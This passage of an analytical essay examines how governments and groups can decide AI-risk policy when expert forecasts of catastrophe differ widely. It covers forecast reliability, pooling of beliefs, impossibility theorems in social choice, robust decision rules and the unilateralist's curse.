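Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better, and concedes that triplets may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating. The two extra questions seem worth asking even if nobody combines the answers. If the organisers of the 2023 debate had asked them, we could more easily tell whether the skeptics had strong evidence of safety or just saw little evidence of danger.

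### Leaving the probabilities out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep both 20% and 0.12% out of public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a doubter with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. They think none of these works for extinction from AI. Asteroid risk is different because scientists can use the many small impacts on record to estimate how often large asteroids strike, and physics to work out the damage.

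A track record doesn't help much with very small probabilities, because it could hardly show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two answer different questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but no human forecaster answers that many either.

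Their other argument, about legitimacy, is that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that "reasonable people can reject". The priors that separate the two groups may be such beliefs. If permissivism is true and the groups differ only in their priors, a government that acted on the 20% estimate could not show the skeptics that they had made a mistake. However, people who reasonably accept that estimate could make a similar complaint about a government that lets companies expose them to the risk.

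Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, a reader objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader adds that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

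A government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide, and its decisions can imply a probability. Suppose it values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a proposed restriction would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, the restriction is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, which is the kind of implicit forecast that Karger described. A government could also reject the restriction because it considers the coercion illegitimate, which implies nothing about the risk.

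With the same invented figures, halving the risk is worth $10 trillion if the risk is 20% and $60 billion if it is 0.12%. Both groups could support a measure that achieved this for $50 billion. But if a government adopted only measures that were worth their cost at every forecast, the lowest forecast would limit what it could spend. A stricter rule would require policies to help even when the risk is negligible, so their other benefits would have to justify their cost.

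Another comment on the essay points out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a forecast of catastrophe already includes assumptions about what governments and companies will do. Some skeptics expected people to respond to danger once they saw it. If the skeptics' 0.12% forecast depends on governments regulating AI, it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to regulate.

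### Official reports

Governments also have to decide how to describe expert disagreement. The main international review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

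The review describes some important disagreements in words. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI "vary widely". It also describes research as divided on how far AI will automate cognitive work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

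This wording avoids false precision and doesn't favour anyone's prior. But it would apply equally well to the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022 and the 208-fold gap between the groups in the 2023 debate. According to a summary of the review reproduced by barnoldlaw (2026), a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Institutions can't do that if all they know about the likelihood is that experts disagree. An official summary of the 2023 debate could instead give both medians, the definition of catastrophe and the range of individual forecasts, and explain that the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed.

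## How should a group decide when its members' priors still differ?

A group can often choose a policy without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of AI catastrophe and cost a share c of the loss that a catastrophe would cause. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure is worth taking when p/2 is greater than c. The skeptical group, at 0.12%, should therefore accept any cost up to 0.06% of the loss, and the concerned group, at 20%, any cost up to 10%. Both should support a measure that costs 0.01% and oppose one that costs 15%. The choice of prior changes the decision only between 0.06% and 10%. (The groups' final forecasts serve as priors here, since they already include the evidence that the groups shared.)

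| Probability of catastrophe | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Skeptical group, 0.12% | 0.06% |
| Geometric pool, 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Linear pool, 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Concerned group, 20% | 10% |

These limits also depend on how much the measure would achieve. Someone who expects governments to react to danger anyway might think the measure would remove only a tenth of the risk, which lowers the limit at 20% from 10% to 2%.

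A group's decision also depends on its members' values. With the earlier figures of $1 trillion for the measure and $100 trillion for avoiding a catastrophe, a skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance should oppose the measure. A skeptic who also counts the lives of future generations might value avoiding a catastrophe at $10,000 trillion. The measure then costs 0.01% of the loss, which is less than 0.12%, so this skeptic should support it. People can therefore want the same policy despite very different priors, and a group making a joint decision has to combine its members' values as well as their beliefs.

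### Why averaging both can overrule everyone

In 1955 Harsanyi considered a society whose members agree on all probabilities and differ only in what they value. He showed that if society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, society's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values. The result does not hold when members' beliefs differ too.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a group can meet three conditions only if its way of combining beliefs is dictatorial, meaning that one member's beliefs always prevail. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. It must adopt any belief that all its members share. It must also prefer one option to another whenever every member does (the Pareto principle).

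Averaging members' probabilities can make a committee indifferent between two options even when every member prefers the same one. Consider a committee of two choosing between two drafts of an AI law. The first draft will speed up AI development if the courts read it broadly and slow it down if they read it narrowly. The second will do the opposite. One member wants faster development and gives the broad reading a 60% chance. The other wants slower development and gives it 40%. Both prefer the first draft, because each thinks it has a 60% chance of producing the result they want. But the average of their probabilities for the broad reading is 50%, which makes the two drafts equally likely to speed up development. A committee that used the average would therefore be indifferent between the drafts, whatever its values.

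Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives the algebraic version of this example and explains that such cases are common. Under Savage's axioms for rational choice, two people with different priors and opposed tastes will agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many pairs of options. Giving one committee member more weight therefore only moves the conflict to another pair.

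Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. If a group and its members all follow Savage's axioms, and the group respects every unanimous strict preference, one member must dictate the group's beliefs or its values. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some or all members are indifferent, no rule satisfies all the requirements. Both results assume some technical conditions, chiefly that the members differ in their beliefs and values.

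A group whose members' priors still differ cannot both choose rationally and always follow the Pareto principle, which says that the group should adopt any preference all its members share. According to Mongin, most writers would give up the Pareto principle. A unanimous preference is not always a good reason for a group to act, though rejecting one may sound undemocratic.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

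*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so the duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, and both prefer to fight.

If the group averages the two men's values, a duel is worth −2 whoever wins, so adopting either man's beliefs wouldn't change the result. A group that used the same weights for beliefs and values would favour the duel only if one man had about 99% of the weight. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, but they don't conclude that society should forbid it.

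Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, which means that people share a preference but not the reasons for it. An outside observer has to rely on the members' reasons, and in the duel those reasons contradict each other. The two committee members who prefer the first draft of the AI law also have contradictory reasons. Each expects the law to do what the other is trying to prevent, so at least one of them is likely to regret it.

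Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto principle only where beliefs agree. Their restricted condition covers options whose outcomes depend on events to which every member gives the same probability, such as the toss of a fair coin. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group should be too. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

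This modest condition greatly restricts how a group can combine its members' probabilities and values. Suppose every member gives some event a 50% chance. Each is then indifferent between getting a good outcome if the event happens and getting the same outcome if it doesn't. The group must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a 50% chance too. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to other events and prove that the group's probabilities must be a linear combination of its members' probabilities, even for events on which they disagree. The group's values must also be a linear combination of its members' values.

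This is another argument for the linear pool, and so for 10.1% over 1.7% if the concerned and skeptical groups get equal weight. A geometric pool can violate the condition because it can change a probability that everyone shares, as in the earlier example with two kinds of catastrophe. But like the earlier axioms, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions it allows one member to get all the weight.

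The condition also assumes that a group should adopt any probability its members share, and Mongin gives an example where it shouldn't. An urn contains a few white balls and many black ones; suppose a tenth are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (zero or two). Someone who drew white says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the observer knows that both drew white and that the number is certainly even, but the linear pool still gives 10%.

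*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection against restricted Pareto, which would make the group follow a shared preference based on such a coincidence. The problem is less serious after a long debate. If the two people in Mongin's example heard each other's answers, both would realise that the number was even.

### No-betting Pareto dominance

Restricted Pareto covers few real policies, since people rarely agree exactly on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that applies even when people disagree. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under some single belief, even one that none of them holds.

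Ann and Bill, for example, bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so both like the bet. But no shared probability could make both expect to gain, since whatever one wins the other loses. Agnes and Barry are considering a start-up that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks it is only 30% but is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. At any shared probability above 1/6, both expect to gain, so their deal passes the test.

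Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses a similar case in AI policy, where a developer promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it will have particular safeguards in place, and will delay the model if necessary. People who expect the ability soon can support the promise because they think it will bring real safeguards, while people who expect the ability much later or never can support it because they think it will require little more than testing.

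Whether this agreement is spurious depends on what the supporters want. Suppose the promise replaces a milder rule that would have applied immediately, and both sides care only about how much regulation there will be:

| | Ability appears | Ability does not appear | Supports the promise if the chance of the ability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | +3 | −1 | above 25% |
| Company | −3 | +1 | below 25% |

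If the campaigner gives the ability 50% and the company gives it 5%, both want the promise, but no single probability could justify it to both. They are betting on whether the promise will take effect. Suppose instead that the company also thinks safeguards would be worth having if the ability appeared, and values that outcome at +1 rather than −3. The company then gains whether or not the ability appears, and both sides gain at any probability above 25%. Carnegie Endowment seems to mean this second kind of agreement, since it says supporters need only agree that certain situations would call for certain safeguards.

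Gilboa and colleagues point out that a regulator could apply the test without knowing anyone's actual beliefs. The regulator would need to know how each side values the outcomes, and could then ask the two sides to name one probability at which both gain.

The test is vulnerable to far-fetched scenarios. Gilboa and colleagues imagine adding a scenario in which a change brings everyone eternal bliss. Even if everyone considers this impossible, the change then passes, because a shared belief in bliss would justify it. Two developers who backed a risky AI project for contradictory reasons could make it pass the same way, by listing a utopia that neither expected. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this in a related method by considering only averages of the members' own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if some members must be wrong, they could all be wrong, so the right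 belief may lie outside that range.

A more basic limitation is that the test applies only to changes everyone already wants. It can't help decide whether to adopt a measure that costs 1% of the loss, which the concerned group would support and the skeptical group would oppose.

### Policies that hold up under every prior

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, let each member treat a range of probabilities as plausible. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under a European climate policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. They prove that if the European Commission wants to respect every preference that both governments hold throughout their ranges, it may use only probabilities that both accept, between 40% and 50%.

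This works only if the ranges overlap. If France's range were 10% to 30%, the Commission would have to ignore one of the governments. A member with a single exact probability either has no influence or forces that probability on everyone else. If the concerned group gave only 20% and the skeptical group only 0.12%, they would have this problem. Treating each group's spread of individual forecasts as its range still wouldn't make the ranges overlap, because the skeptics' forecasts stop at 2% and the concerned group's begin at 2.4%.

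When ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues fall back on a weaker principle. The group has to respect a shared preference only when its members value the possible outcomes in the same way. It can then use any averages of its members' probabilities, which for the two groups again means anything from 0.12% to 20%. The common rules for making decisions with such a range give very different answers for the measure that halves the risk:

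| Rule | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Act only if the measure is worthwhile at every probability | 0.06% |
| Keep the largest possible regret as small as possible | 5.0% |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | 10% |

Requiring approval at every probability leaves the decision to the skeptics, while the worst-case rule leaves it to the concerned group. The highest expected loss is 20% of the total without the measure and 10% plus the cost with it, so under this rule the measure is worthwhile at any cost below 10%. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps a set of averages of its members' priors, and a planner who applies the worst-case rule judges each policy by its worst result within that set.

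Regret here means how much worse an option is than the best available one, judged at a given probability. Adopting the measure causes the most regret if the skeptics are right, and rejecting it causes the most regret if the concerned group is right. These regrets are equal at a cost of 5.03%, which is also the limit under an equally weighted linear pool. An official can also take a weighted average of the best and worst cases, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. For this measure, putting 30% of the weight on the worst case gives the same decision as a linear pool with 30% of the weight on the concerned group, so choosing how cautious to be is the same as choosing how much each prior counts.

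The main objection to the worst-case rule is that the most alarmed member determines the result. If the range included the highest final forecast in the 2023 debate, 55%, the limit would rise from 10% to 27.5%, even if every other participant disagreed. A forecast of 100% would raise it to 50%. Caution may be reasonable when a loss is irreversible, but the rule doesn't account for how many people share the alarm or how good their reasons are.

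The rule does not always favour restrictions, either. Suppose one member thinks a restriction would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while another thinks it would raise the risk from 1% to 25%, perhaps by handing the lead to a reckless rival. The highest estimate is 20% without the restriction and 25% with it, so under the rule the group should reject it. If the second member said 15% instead of 25%, the group would adopt the restriction as long as its other drawbacks were less bad than a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk, even though that member would still expect it to make catastrophe fifteen times as likely.

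*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) uses AI regulation to introduce the problem of a planner who combines everyone's values but worries that their beliefs may all be distorted. Under the paper's assumptions, this planner always adopts one person's beliefs rather than averaging. The planner distrusts an average because it is a statistical artefact with less support than either of the original beliefs, much as nobody in the 2023 debate had a theory that implied 10.1%. Mudekereza finds that averaging becomes possible if people have different tastes and also share some beliefs. The two groups' medians, treated as exact probabilities, don't meet the second condition.

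### When anyone can act alone

All these rules assume the group decides together. If each member can act alone, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

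This can happen even if everyone wants what is best for all. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability q of wrongly thinking a harmful action worthwhile, the probability that at least one of N agents takes it is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

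Differences in priors can have the same effect without any random error. Suppose releasing an AI system would bring benefits worth 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. A developer who thinks the release has a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe will go ahead, while one who puts the chance at 20% will not. If either can release the system alone, the less worried developer's prior determines the outcome. When an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution.

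Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a rational agent should ask how good an action would be if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, each of two agents should act only if their own estimate of the action's value is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. But this calculation assumes a common prior, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge is a problem. A skeptical developer who thinks the others held back because of their priors, not because of anything they knew, has no reason to become more cautious.

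Bostrom and colleagues also propose a remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought", in which each agent accepts a group decision, such as a majority vote, while continuing to disagree with it. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have sometimes been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures.

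Restraint by one agent doesn't solve the problem either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI company Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. It dropped this promise in February 2026 because, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, pausing is pointless while everyone else races ahead. If only the most cautious companies pause, the decision passes to companies that think the risk is lower.

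### Who should have authority over the prior?

A vote among those able to build advanced AI could still be biased. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged a project harmful may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so they would have no vote. This bias may be smaller than expected in AI, since the heads of several leading companies have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Bostrom and colleagues mention two other groups that could vote, people competent to judge the project and everyone it would affect, but don't choose between them.

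The case for experts is that they know the most about AI and are least likely to misread new evidence. Giving them authority over the prior as well assumes that this knowledge makes their starting points better, which their record so far doesn't establish. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an expert, and a government that chose its advisers by profession would settle many decisions through that choice. For a measure that halves the risk of extinction from AI, the AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament justifies a cost of up to 1.5% of the loss from extinction, while the superforecasters' median forecast justifies only up to 0.19%.

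The case for using an elected official's prior is different. Mongin describes the principle of democratic sovereignty, under which political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people, who may appoint legislators and hold them accountable. An official who uses one prior throughout can also make consistent decisions about many policies, which is hard for a committee that bargains over each one. But voters have to be able to hold the official accountable for a bad prior, and they hardly can when catastrophes are rare. If the concerned group's 20% is right and the yearly risk is constant until 2100, an official who does nothing still has about a 99% chance of completing a four-year term before any catastrophe. Voters would therefore see the burden of any precautions the official took, but would almost never see the harm from neglecting them.

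Winning an election also does not entitle an official to ignore everyone else's beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worry that if people's beliefs and tastes really could not be combined, a ruling party might feel free to disregard the minority. They consider the impossibility theorems a poor excuse for this, because the theorems assume that a group should respect agreements like the one between the duellists.

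The argument for counting the public's prior is that the public bears the risk. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two of the three agents able to carry out a project favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. It seems wrong to count only the three agents' views. However, using the public's prior assumes that people have a reasonably stable opinion about the probability, which is doubtful given how much the question's format changed answers in the public survey described earlier.

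A group can hold a referendum on a particular measure without asking voters to state a probability. Mongin thinks democratic sovereignty can legitimise a choice even when the people who vote for it don't share a preference or the reasons for one. An official learns from the result what to do about that measure, but not which prior to use for the next one. The referendum also leaves out people in other countries and those not yet born, who would bear much of the loss.
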